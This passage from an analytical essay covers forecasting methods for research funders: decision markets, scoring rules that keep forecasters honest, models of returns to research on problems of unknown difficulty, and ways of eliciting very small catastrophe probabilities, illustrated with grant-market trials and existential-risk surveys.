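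Hanson concedes that both sets of prices are badly biased. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set prices, new information arrives, and then someone decides. An organisation can avoid that order by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand, letting people with inside knowledge trade, or following the prices automatically. If it doesn't know when it will want to decide, it can hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson also considers the problem rare. His example, in which a board knows more than the traders about whether to dismiss a chief executive, was built as a worst case, and most of the variations he tried did not lead to the wrong choice.

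His reply is correct, but it applies to few research funders. In the worked example, the bias would disappear if the prices already reflected the funders' inside knowledge and the prices alone settled the decision. Most research funders instead deliberate for months, consult experts in private, and talk to other donors whose plans the traders cannot see. A funder who treats market prices as one input among several will usually create the order of events that Hanson warns against.

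### Paying forecasters who can steer the decision

Letting prices decide automatically creates a different problem, because forecasters can then profit from lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The operator pays experts for how much they improve on the previous forecast, and cancels the market for the option not taken.

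If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, where she had nothing to correct, and she scores zero. If she corrects solar to 1/3 but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. Her expected score for the correction is then 2/9 of a point, and nobody tests her claim about wind. The company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make every expert in such a market do best by being honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, extended the result to any market in which some option might have no chance of selection. They also found a solution. The decision maker gives every option some chance and divides the score for the chosen option by the chance it had. The chances then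 cancel out:

> expected payment = Σ (chance of choosing the option) × (expected score for the option ÷ chance of choosing it) = Σ expected score for the option

An expert therefore expects the same payment as if the operator could observe and score every option, and gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions they know are less likely to be marked, unless the assistant gives those questions proportionally more weight.

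The funder can still choose the best option most of the time, but the rarer the alternative, the more erratic the payments become. Suppose an improved forecast about area B would earn a forecaster 10 dollars in an ordinary market. Leaving aside luck in the outcome itself, the payments look like this:

| Chance that the funder chooses B | Payment if the funder chooses B | Average payment | Standard deviation |
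|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 percent | $100 | $10 | $30 |
| 1 percent | $1,000 | $10 | about $99 |
| 0.1 percent | $10,000 | $10 | about $316 |

If an option has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, a forecaster who improves its forecast earns nothing 99 times out of 100. After doing this in 100 separate decisions, she still has a 37 percent chance of never having been paid. Penalties are also multiplied by 100, so a mistake that would normally cost her 10 dollars could cost 1,000. The funder needs a larger reserve too, because if the most it could owe in an ordinary market is 10,000 dollars, it could now owe a million. Chen and colleagues give a rule for the smallest chance the funder can afford to assign an option, which is the most it could owe on that option in an ordinary market divided by its budget. With a maximum of 10,000 dollars per area and a budget of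 200,000 dollars, each area needs at least a 5 percent chance, and the favourite can have 95 percent.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how to run the same scheme with ordinary contracts. Each contract pays one dollar divided by the option's chance of selection if the funder chooses that option and the event happens, and nothing otherwise. If B has a 1 percent chance of selection, a contract on an event that has a 30 percent chance of happening under B still costs 30 cents, but it pays 100 dollars if the funder chooses B and the event happens. Buyers get no refund when the funder chooses A. They can never lose more than they paid, so the operator need not collect penalties. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, added a form of insurance that moves the operator's risk to a third party.

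The guarantee of honesty depends on assumptions that a research funder should check. It assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment and treat each forecast separately. Someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead the others first and profit by correcting them later. It also assumes that nobody has a stake in the decision outside the market. An applicant hoping for 10 million dollars has far more to gain from the funding decision than from a 10-dollar payment for an accurate forecast. Finally, forecasters have to believe that the funder will pay for the less promising area if the lottery selects it. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would keep such a promise, and think that practical use will probably require a more credible design.

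A funder who wants to avoid lotteries can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay the expert according to how well things turn out. Chen and colleagues show in the 2014 paper that the expert then does best by naming the option the funder would prefer. The funder learns which area to support but gets no reliable estimate of how much better that area is.

### Forecasts that influence the decision

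Forecasts can also change the events they describe. A prediction of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) simplify this example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In their version, the government acts whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50 percent, and acting always works. A high forecast then prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so no single forecast can be correct. Two conditional forecasts can both be correct: many cases without distancing and few with it.

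The same applies to a funder who pays for research only when the forecast risk is high. Asking for the risk with and without the grant gives forecasters a question with a correct answer if the forecast affects the risk only through the grant. That condition may not hold if the funder publishes the forecasts, because an alarming one could bring in other donors or prompt new laws, whatever the funder does. The funder can keep the forecasts private until everyone has decided, or add the likely reactions to the conditions of the question. In their main analysis, Boeken and colleagues also assume that nothing else affects both the decision and the outcome, so conditioning on the grant does not remove the bias from the safe and dangerous states.

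Even with a well-posed question, ordinary scoring can reward a forecaster for steering the funder towards the more predictable project. Suppose a funder will back whichever of two projects has the better forecast, and their true chances of success are 50 and 25 percent. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the first project gets the money and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she instead reports 20 percent for the first and 25 for the second, the second gets the money and her expected penalty falls to 0.19. This is a serious defect for research funding, because the most valuable projects may be the hardest to predict.

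Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One pays the forecaster mainly for how good the outcome is for the funder, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be worth less to the forecaster than the difference between the options, or it could tempt the forecaster to steer again. For areas A and B, that difference is five in a million in the probability of human survival. If the forecaster valued survival at a million dollars, the bonus would have to stay below $5.

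The other remedy is to score a forecaster only on the estimated gap between her forecast and the true probability, so that an option's unpredictability does not lower her score. This requires at least two observed outcomes for each option. It could work for a funder that makes many similar small grants and checks the results within a few years, but it cannot work for a catastrophe that happens at most once.

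### Grant markets in practice

In 2025, Optimism, a collective that governs a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared a decision market with its usual grants committee. Optimism hoped that rewarding people for accuracy would produce more thoughtful decisions. The market and the committee each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets users had deposited in each project on the Superchain over 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

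Two projects appeared in both top fives. The market's five grew by about 32.5 million dollars more than the committee's, mostly because of Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's five included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer in either group. The lists differed by only three projects each, and one project accounted for most of the gap, so the result is weak evidence about which method would win again. A critic on Optimism's forum said that the committee had worked from a bare list of names and that a random selection would have made a better comparison. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to collect applications as it usually did.

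The market overestimated the total growth of its five projects, predicting about 239 million dollars when the actual figure was about 31 million. Optimism suspects that play money gave forecasters no reason to avoid inflated numbers, that the market's starting settings raised prices, and that some people traded to influence which projects won. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, recorded no growth. Some participants seem to have confused deposits in the project with the use of its token elsewhere.

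The question's wording caused a more basic problem, because nobody forecast growth without the grant. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, forecasters were asked how much each project would grow "if they receive 100K OP". A project that was already growing fast could therefore win even if the grant made no difference to it. To test whether the grants increased growth, Optimism compared projects just above and just below the cut-off, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical prices. The grants appeared to increase growth at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier trend. Five funded and 17 unfunded projects are too few to rule out a real effect, but the result is what one would expect if the market had mainly picked projects that were already doing well.

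The Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on another blockchain project, asked for both forecasts in a follow-up. As Geer (2025) describes, four lending projects competed in July 2025 for one grant of 100,000 dollars. Over five days, 29 forecasters traded more than 70,000 dollars on how large each project's deposits would be with and without the grant, and the project with the largest predicted difference won. The winner, Morpho, reached average deposits of 207 million dollars, 11.8 percent more than expected. This result tests the forecast with the grant, but Morpho's deposits without it remain unknown, so the trial cannot show whether the predicted difference was right. The foundation concluded that future markets need stronger protection against bias from insiders.

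## Estimating how research spending changes the risk

However carefully a funder words the question, forecasters still have to estimate a difference of perhaps a few chances in a million, and few people have any feeling for numbers that small. Modellers therefore break the path from the grant to the catastrophe into links:

- From money to researcher time: how much more research happens because of the grant?
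- From researcher time to a result: given that extra research, how much more likely is a solution before the danger arrives?
- From a result to adoption: given a solution, how likely are the people who control the danger to use it in time?
- From adoption to lower risk: given adoption, by how many percentage points does the probability of catastrophe fall?

> risk reduction = increase in P(result) × P(adoption | result) × fall in risk after adoption

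Some links are fairly easy to estimate. Sempere assumes one AI safety researcher costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 67 to 143 years of work, if the field can hire enough researchers.

### Other routes and related links

A chain describes only one route from the grant to lower risk. The grant may also train people who later solve a different problem, and a forecaster who leaves that out will underrate it. Ignoring other ways the world might avoid the danger, such as a treaty, will lead the forecaster to overrate it. The effects of several routes can't just be added together. If two independent safeguards would each stop the same disaster half the time, together they would stop it 75 percent of the time.

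Splitting a path into many steps can also distort the estimate. Someone who cautiously gives each of ten steps an 80 percent chance ends up with 11 percent for the whole path, even if they would have said 50 percent when asked about it directly.

Multiplying the links as if they were independent can also cause large errors. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile:

| | Cooperative world | Hostile world | Average |
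|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant produces a solution | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Chance of adoption | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the averages gives 150 microdooms. Multiplying within each world gives 600 and 10, which average to 305, about twice as much. The first estimate is too low because solutions mostly appear in the cooperative world, so the chance of adoption given a solution is 42 percent instead of 30 percent.

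Multiplying the averages can also overstate the reduction in risk. If cooperative governments would have dealt with most of the danger anyway, adoption might remove 1 point in the cooperative world and 3 in the hostile one. The true figure is then 115 microdooms, but multiplying the averages still gives 150.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The link between researcher time and results is especially hard to estimate because nobody knows how much work an unsolved problem needs. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a simple model in which each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and is solved completely once spending reaches D, but any smaller amount achieves nothing.

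The model is for problems whose difficulty, D, people cannot guess even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that nobody should be more than 30 percent confident that D lies within any particular tenfold range. He then treats D as log-uniform, which means that every tenfold range within the plausible limits is equally likely. For example, D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion.

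Suppose a field has already spent x without success, and that D is at most b. The chance that a further sum d solves the problem is the share of the logarithmic scale from x to b that the new money covers:

> P(the increment solves the problem) = ln((x + d)/x) / ln(b/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If b is 1,000 times x, about ten doublings of total spending cover the whole range, and each has about a 10 percent chance of containing the solution. The first doubling costs x, but the last costs about 500x.

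Returns are diminishing, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Once the field has spent 2x without success, the remaining range is narrower, and the next doubling has an 11 percent chance of success instead of 10. But that doubling costs twice as much as the last, so the chance per dollar still nearly halves.

Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. The chance per dollar is then α/x, where x is past spending and α describes how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. This is again inversely proportional to past spending, so the choice between the two distributions matters less than one might expect.

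The model fails if people know more than it assumes. If a solution needs a clinical trial that costs 50 million dollars, the first 10 million cannot produce that solution. If a slow but certain method exists, much of the probability of finding a solution belongs at the spending level that method requires. If the problem may have no solution, the forecaster has to multiply the model's result by the chance that a solution exists.

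### Comparing two areas

The formula can provide the missing estimate of how research spending changes the risk in areas A and B. The other figures below are invented, and b is 1,000 times past spending in both areas.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Chance that another $10 million solves the problem | 0.14% | 2.6% |
| Chance of adoption after a solution | 30% | 10% |
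| Risk removed by adoption, in percentage points | 2 | 0.1 |
| Risk reduction, in microdooms | 8.6 | 2.6 |

For area A, the chance of a solution is ln(1.01)/ln(1,000), and for area B it is ln(1.2)/ln(1,000). The money is 18 times as likely to solve B's problem, because B has received so little funding. A is still the better investment, because a solution there would be worth 60 times as much once the chance of adoption is included.

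A forecaster can test this ranking by changing one input at a time until B catches up:

| Input | Change in A that makes the areas equal | Change in B that makes the areas equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | Falls from 30% to 9% | Rises from 10% to 33% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | Falls from 2 to 0.6 | Rises from 0.1 to 0.33 |
| Past spending (b stays at 1,000 times this sum) | Rises from $1 billion to $3.3 billion | Falls from $50 million to $12 million |
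| Upper bound b, as a multiple of past spending | Rises from 1,000 to 6.7 billion | Falls from 1,000 to 8 |

Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of three about adoption or the risk removed. The upper bound for A matters less, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Raising it from a thousand to a million times past spending halves A's result to 4.3 microdooms, which is still higher than B's. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, considers this fortunate because the upper bound requires the most guesswork of any input.

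Testing one input at a time can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. A stays ahead of B if either its chance of adoption or the risk it removes is halved, but B moves ahead if both are halved.

### Returns across a whole field

Most research areas contain many problems, and the grant might solve any of them. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that the output of a whole field also tends to grow with the logarithm of total spending. If the difficulty of the field's problems is spread over several powers of ten and researchers solve the easiest first, each doubling of spending yields roughly the same benefit.

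Cotton-Barratt offers some evidence for this. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States have also stayed roughly steady while spending on drug research rose exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that other causes could explain this. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root rule, a field doubles its output when its total spending quadruples, so returns diminish more slowly than under a logarithmic rule.

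Funders use the logarithmic rule as a starting point. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes Open Philanthropy's view that returns to grantmaking are "logarithmic by default". A comparison of AI safety with research on resilient foods uses the same assumption.

The argument also assumes that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to its benefit. Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the greatest benefits. In those cases, the remaining breakthroughs bring smaller benefits than the ones already made. In a field where the most valuable problems are the hardest, a small grant will mostly pay for solutions to minor ones, so multiplying the grant's chance of success by the average benefit will overstate its value.

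Spending money quickly can reduce its effect too. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research output, describes a common model in which technology improves at this rate:

> growth rate of the technology = θ × (level already reached)^−β × (current research input)^λ

θ sets the overall scale. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances, and λ measures the returns to adding research effort at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling this year's effort speeds up progress by only 41 percent, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. Cotton-Barratt's formula leaves this out, since 10 million dollars counts the same whether a field spends it in one year or ten. That matters more for area B, where 10 million could easily exceed the field's annual budget.

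### Results that would have come anyway

The figures of 8.6 and 2.6 microdooms rest on the assumption that nobody else spends anything on the problem before the danger arrives. Usually others would solve it later, so the grant only makes the solution come sooner. Cotton-Barratt treats this as the normal case for research, and assumes that other funders do not change their plans in response to the grant.

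Suppose the danger arrives on a known date, and others spend 100 million dollars a year on area A until then. The grant makes the difference only if the problem turns out to need more than the others will have spent by that date, but no more than 10 million dollars extra. If X is the field's total by that date without the grant, the chance of this is:

> P(the increment makes the difference) = ln((X + d)/X) / ln(b/x)

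If the danger arrives in ten years, A's total will have reached 2 billion dollars, which halves the value of the grant. Here are the results in microdooms, if adoption is immediate:

| Arrival of the danger | A, with $100 million a year from others | B, with $10 million a year from others | B, with nothing from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| In 10 years | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
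| In 30 years | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

If nobody else would fund B, the grant keeps its full value, because the result would not otherwise arrive in time. B then overtakes A if the danger is more than about 23 years away. If others also fund B, A stays ahead at every date in the table.

The calculation changes a little when the date is uncertain. Suppose the danger from A is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so that having an adopted solution removes 0.1 percentage points of risk per year. The grant brings any solution forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The field has a 16 percent chance of finding one within the 20 years, and adoption has a 30 percent chance:

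> 0.1 years × 0.1 points per year × 16% × 30% = 0.00048 points, or 4.8 microdooms

Cotton-Barratt uses similar reasoning for research with lasting benefits. Under his simplifying assumptions, including steadily growing funding, the value of an extra dollar is roughly:

> p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has risen from z to y. For nuclear fusion, he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. With these guesses, each extra dollar of spending would bring $22 of benefit.

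Other funders may respond to a grant. Cotton-Barratt notes that early work can attract money by showing that a problem is worth attention, or drive it away by using up the best opportunities. AI may also change how soon the same results would arrive without the grant. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, writes that every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe. If that works, AI systems could soon repeat much of what human safety researchers produce today, and a grant made now would mainly be valuable for results needed before then.

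### Using ranges instead of single numbers

Inputs such as a 30 percent chance of adoption or a 2-point reduction in risk from a solution are uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each single number with a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the risk reduction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show the average effect and how often each research area reduces risk the most.

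In this version of the original comparison, only the risk removed is uncertain. The forecaster is 90 percent sure that it lies between 0.4 and 10 points for A, and between 0.02 and 0.5 points for B, with the earlier values as the medians. If both distributions are lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), A averages about 14 microdooms and B about 4.3. Both averages are higher than before because the largest values pull them up. B scores higher than A in about 20 percent of the runs.

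The simulation can first draw whether the world is cooperative or hostile, then draw the other inputs to match. This keeps the inputs correlated and avoids the error of multiplying averages. A simulation that draws every input separately still makes that error, even with thousands of draws.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies the method to a whole economy. His central assumptions imply that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years on reducing the risk from AI. When he changed one input at a time, the best level of spending never fell below 5 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with wide ranges for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the time until the danger arrives and other inputs. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because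 the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

A funder with a fixed budget should average the effect per dollar rather than the cost per unit of effect. In his simulation of the AI safety community's past effect, Sempere found a median cost of about 27 million dollars per basis point of risk reduced (100 microdooms), but an average cost of about 94 billion. The average is dominated by runs in which the community achieved almost nothing, because the cost per basis point in those runs is enormous. The average effect was 0.136 basis points per million dollars, equivalent to one basis point for about 7.4 million. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against the related mistake of using a single best guess for difficulty in such a calculation.

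Whether simulations make estimates more accurate is unclear. EdoArad (2024), in *Open Questions in Cost-Effectiveness Modeling*, lists this as an unanswered question.

### Published estimates

Several authors have published figures for how much risk reduction money can buy. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that surveys of existential risk researchers typically give 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars for an effective project. In a report for Rethink Priorities (2023), Laura Duffy built twelve scenarios from four inputs: the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the effect if it is good, and the relative size of the harm if it is bad. Here are the published figures for 10 million dollars:

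| Source | Microdooms per $10 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, central assumptions | about 0.001 | An assumption that a full year of US GDP would remove a quarter of a 1 percent risk |
| Surveys cited by Clatterbuck | 0.1 to 10 | Researchers' judgement |
| Rethink Priorities, nine scenarios Duffy considers at least possible | 0.2 to 7.2 | Assumed inputs |
| Rethink Priorities, three scenarios Duffy considers implausible | 55 to 567 | Assumed inputs |
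| Sempere, AI safety community | 0.8 to 560 | A guess at the community's total effect, divided by its cost |

The highest estimate is more than 100,000 times the lowest. Jones's figure is low partly because it averages over trillions of dollars of spending, and the best opportunities would run out long before that much was spent. None of the figures comes from observing a change in existential risk. Sempere chose 2 percent as the upper limit for the AI safety community's effect after judging that the true figure was definitely below 5 percent. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned his work, suspected that the effect could be larger.

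Agreement between published figures is weak evidence, because some authors base their figures on other authors' work. Sempere reports that one unpublished set of estimates was derived by working backwards from the forum user Linch's figure of 100 million to 1 billion dollars per basis point, which was based on a gut feeling about available grants. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* takes its assumption about what spending can achieve from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose biosecurity estimate Thorstad also reworked.

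Other figures measure what risk reduction is worth, not what it costs. One forum user's figure of 3.5 billion dollars per basis point is based on the value of saving people alive today. Open Philanthropy's estimate of 20 billion, which Cotra discussed in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), appears to be the cost below which reducing risk would beat spending on global development. Sempere compares confusing worth with cost to paying 6,000 dollars for headphones because they are worth that much to you, when excellent ones cost less than 500.

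### Are the numbers worth having?

One objection is that these models make guesses look precise. The figure of 8.6 microdooms has two significant digits, but each of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Sempere, who recommends such estimates only with reservations, warns that they may not convince anyone else, and that in extreme cases even their author may not trust them. Cotton-Barratt thought that his modelling assumptions would usually introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three. Even if he is right, an error of three is nearly enough to reverse the order of A and B, which differ by a factor of 3.3, and errors in the inputs could add to it.

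A funder who chooses without a model still makes the same guesses, but without stating them, and a model shows which of them matter. In Duffy's scenarios, for example, raising the chance that an effect is good from 55 to 90 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, doubled the expected reduction in risk from 0.8 to 1.6 basis points per billion dollars. Clatterbuck concludes that the chance of doing harm is extremely important for projects with realistic effects, but that a project that could reduce risk by a very large amount can be worthwhile despite a substantial chance of backfiring.

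I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but a model can only test the guesses it contains.

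## Collecting forecasts of very small risks and differences

Most of the inputs to such a model come from people's judgement, and rounding their answers can hide or exaggerate a tiny effect. Suppose a grant would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, ten times the effect of area A in the first example. If forecasters answer in whole percentages, one who thinks the risk would fall from 5 to 4.99 percent writes 5 both times. Another who thinks it would fall from 4.505 to 4.495 percent writes 5 and then 4, which makes the effect look 100 times too large.

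If baselines were spread evenly, about one forecaster in 100 would cross a rounding boundary like this, and the panel's average would still be near 0.01 points. But in a panel of 100 the standard error would be as large as the effect, and reducing it to a tenth of the effect would take 10,000 forecasters. Real forecasters also favour round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so even 10,000 answers might miss the effect.

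Baselines cause more trouble than rounding because, as in the first example, forecasters disagree about them by far more than the size of the effect. If a funder asked one group for the risk with the grant and another for the risk without it, the difference between their answers would mostly reflect differences between the groups. If baselines had a standard deviation of 5 points, each group would need about 500,000 people to reduce the standard error of that difference to 0.01 points. Asking every forecaster for both numbers removes this problem because each person's baseline cancels out, but only if the answers are precise enough to show a difference.

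Some evidence suggests that the fine detail in forecasts is informative. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which precise forecasts of political events became less accurate when researchers grouped them into broad ranges. That study does not show that anyone can distinguish a risk of ten in a million from one of twenty in a million.

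### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked experts and superforecasters for the probabilities of several global disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts:

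| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but as a ratio they disagreed almost equally about both. The experts' forecast of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

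People who gave high forecasts for one danger tended to give high forecasts for the others, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in general pessimism. If so, a forecaster's comparison of two dangers could be more reliable than either forecast alone, which would help a funder who only has to rank area A and area B.

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another. Some later offered explanations in comments on the announcement. One had worked in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated subjects in written comment threads. The tournament's researchers noticed that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the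 next few years. They suggested this was because people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong.

The expert median also depends on who joined and who stayed. About 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so a funder cannot use their records to decide which group to trust.

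These numbers are now four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In the panel's ninth wave, in 2026, the institute returned to catastrophic risk. It asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10 percent of people, and separately for the chance of one that AI directly causes (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Asking for both lets the organisers check that nobody gives the second a higher probability than the first.

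Forecasts still depend a great deal on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That outcome covers more than extinction, and people who attend such a summit are likely to be more worried than most.

### Percentages, odds and reference events

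The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates from the general public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

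The survey changed both the answer format and the list of examples, so its results cannot show which of them affected the answers. A box marked "percent" may lead people to give numbers between 1 and 99, while examples about lightning and presidents may lead them to give numbers in the millions. Commenters on the announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events, such as rolling a five with a die, written as odds.

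Nobody knows how much the format affects experts. In the same discussion, an employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought it affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would fall from 3 percent to 0.003 percent.

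Asking for odds instead of percentages changed the public's estimates of each danger far more than it changed how the dangers compared. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for extinction from any cause (2 out of 5) when people answered in percentages, and 50 percent when they answered in odds. This is one survey of laypeople, and group medians can hide how individuals answered, but it suggests that a funder should trust answers about which danger is larger more than answers about how large either one is.

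Odds in the form "1 in X" are a poor way to express the effect of a grant. A fall from 5 to 4.999 percent, for example, becomes a fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20.004. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing chances with different denominators, because readers may take the larger denominator for the larger risk and rank 1 in 700 above 1 in 500. It finds frequencies useful for probabilities below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals, and suggests showing the same number in more than one format. A funder could therefore ask for chances in a million and display the percentage beside them. The same fall would then be from 50,000 to 49,990 in a million, and the difference of ten is easy to see. The reference events should range from common to extremely rare, and the funder can give half the panel a different list to check whether the choice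 of events affects the answers.

Engineers usually avoid asking anyone to estimate a tiny probability directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure. As with the chain from a grant to lower risk, analysts combined the probabilities of smaller steps, which here were failures that people could observe. If three failures each have a 1 in 100 chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 1 in a million. Jackson and colleagues point out that this works when people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they often can't for AI. They add that it remains hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts even for the separate steps.

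### Asking how much a measure would help

A funder can ask forecasters for the risk with and without a measure, or ask by what fraction the measure would lower the risk. The second question suits small effects better, because forecasters can agree on the relative reduction even if they disagree about the baseline. The wording should allow zero and negative answers, since "By how much would this reduce the risk?" suggests that the measure works. The funder also needs the baseline, for the reasons given earlier.

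Williams and colleagues used relative reductions in their nuclear study. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. In a second survey a month later, they asked how six policies would change that probability, first singly and then all together. The two most popular were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident and plans how to prevent them. Participants also estimated how likely each policy was, and how likely it would be if someone spent 500 million dollars on getting it adopted. The medians were:

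| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Relative reduction from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Relative reduction from the reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Relative reduction from all six policies | 50% | 42% |
| Chance of the network, before and after the funding | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Chance of the reviews, before and after the funding | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |

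The two groups differed by a factor of five about the baseline but by a factor of two or less about what each policy would do. These answers also contain every link between money and risk, so a funder can multiply them. For the network, the experts' medians give:

> 10 percentage points × 25% × 5% = 0.125 percentage points, or 1,250 chances in a million

The same calculation gives 1,500 in a million for the reviews. With the superforecasters' medians, it gives 120 in a million for the network and 30 for the reviews. The reviews are therefore slightly ahead on the experts' numbers, while the network is ahead by a factor of four on the superforecasters'. Both groups thought the network would reduce risk more than the reviews if each existed. The rankings differ because the experts thought funding would raise the chance of the reviews happening more than the chance of the network being built,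 and the superforecasters thought the opposite.

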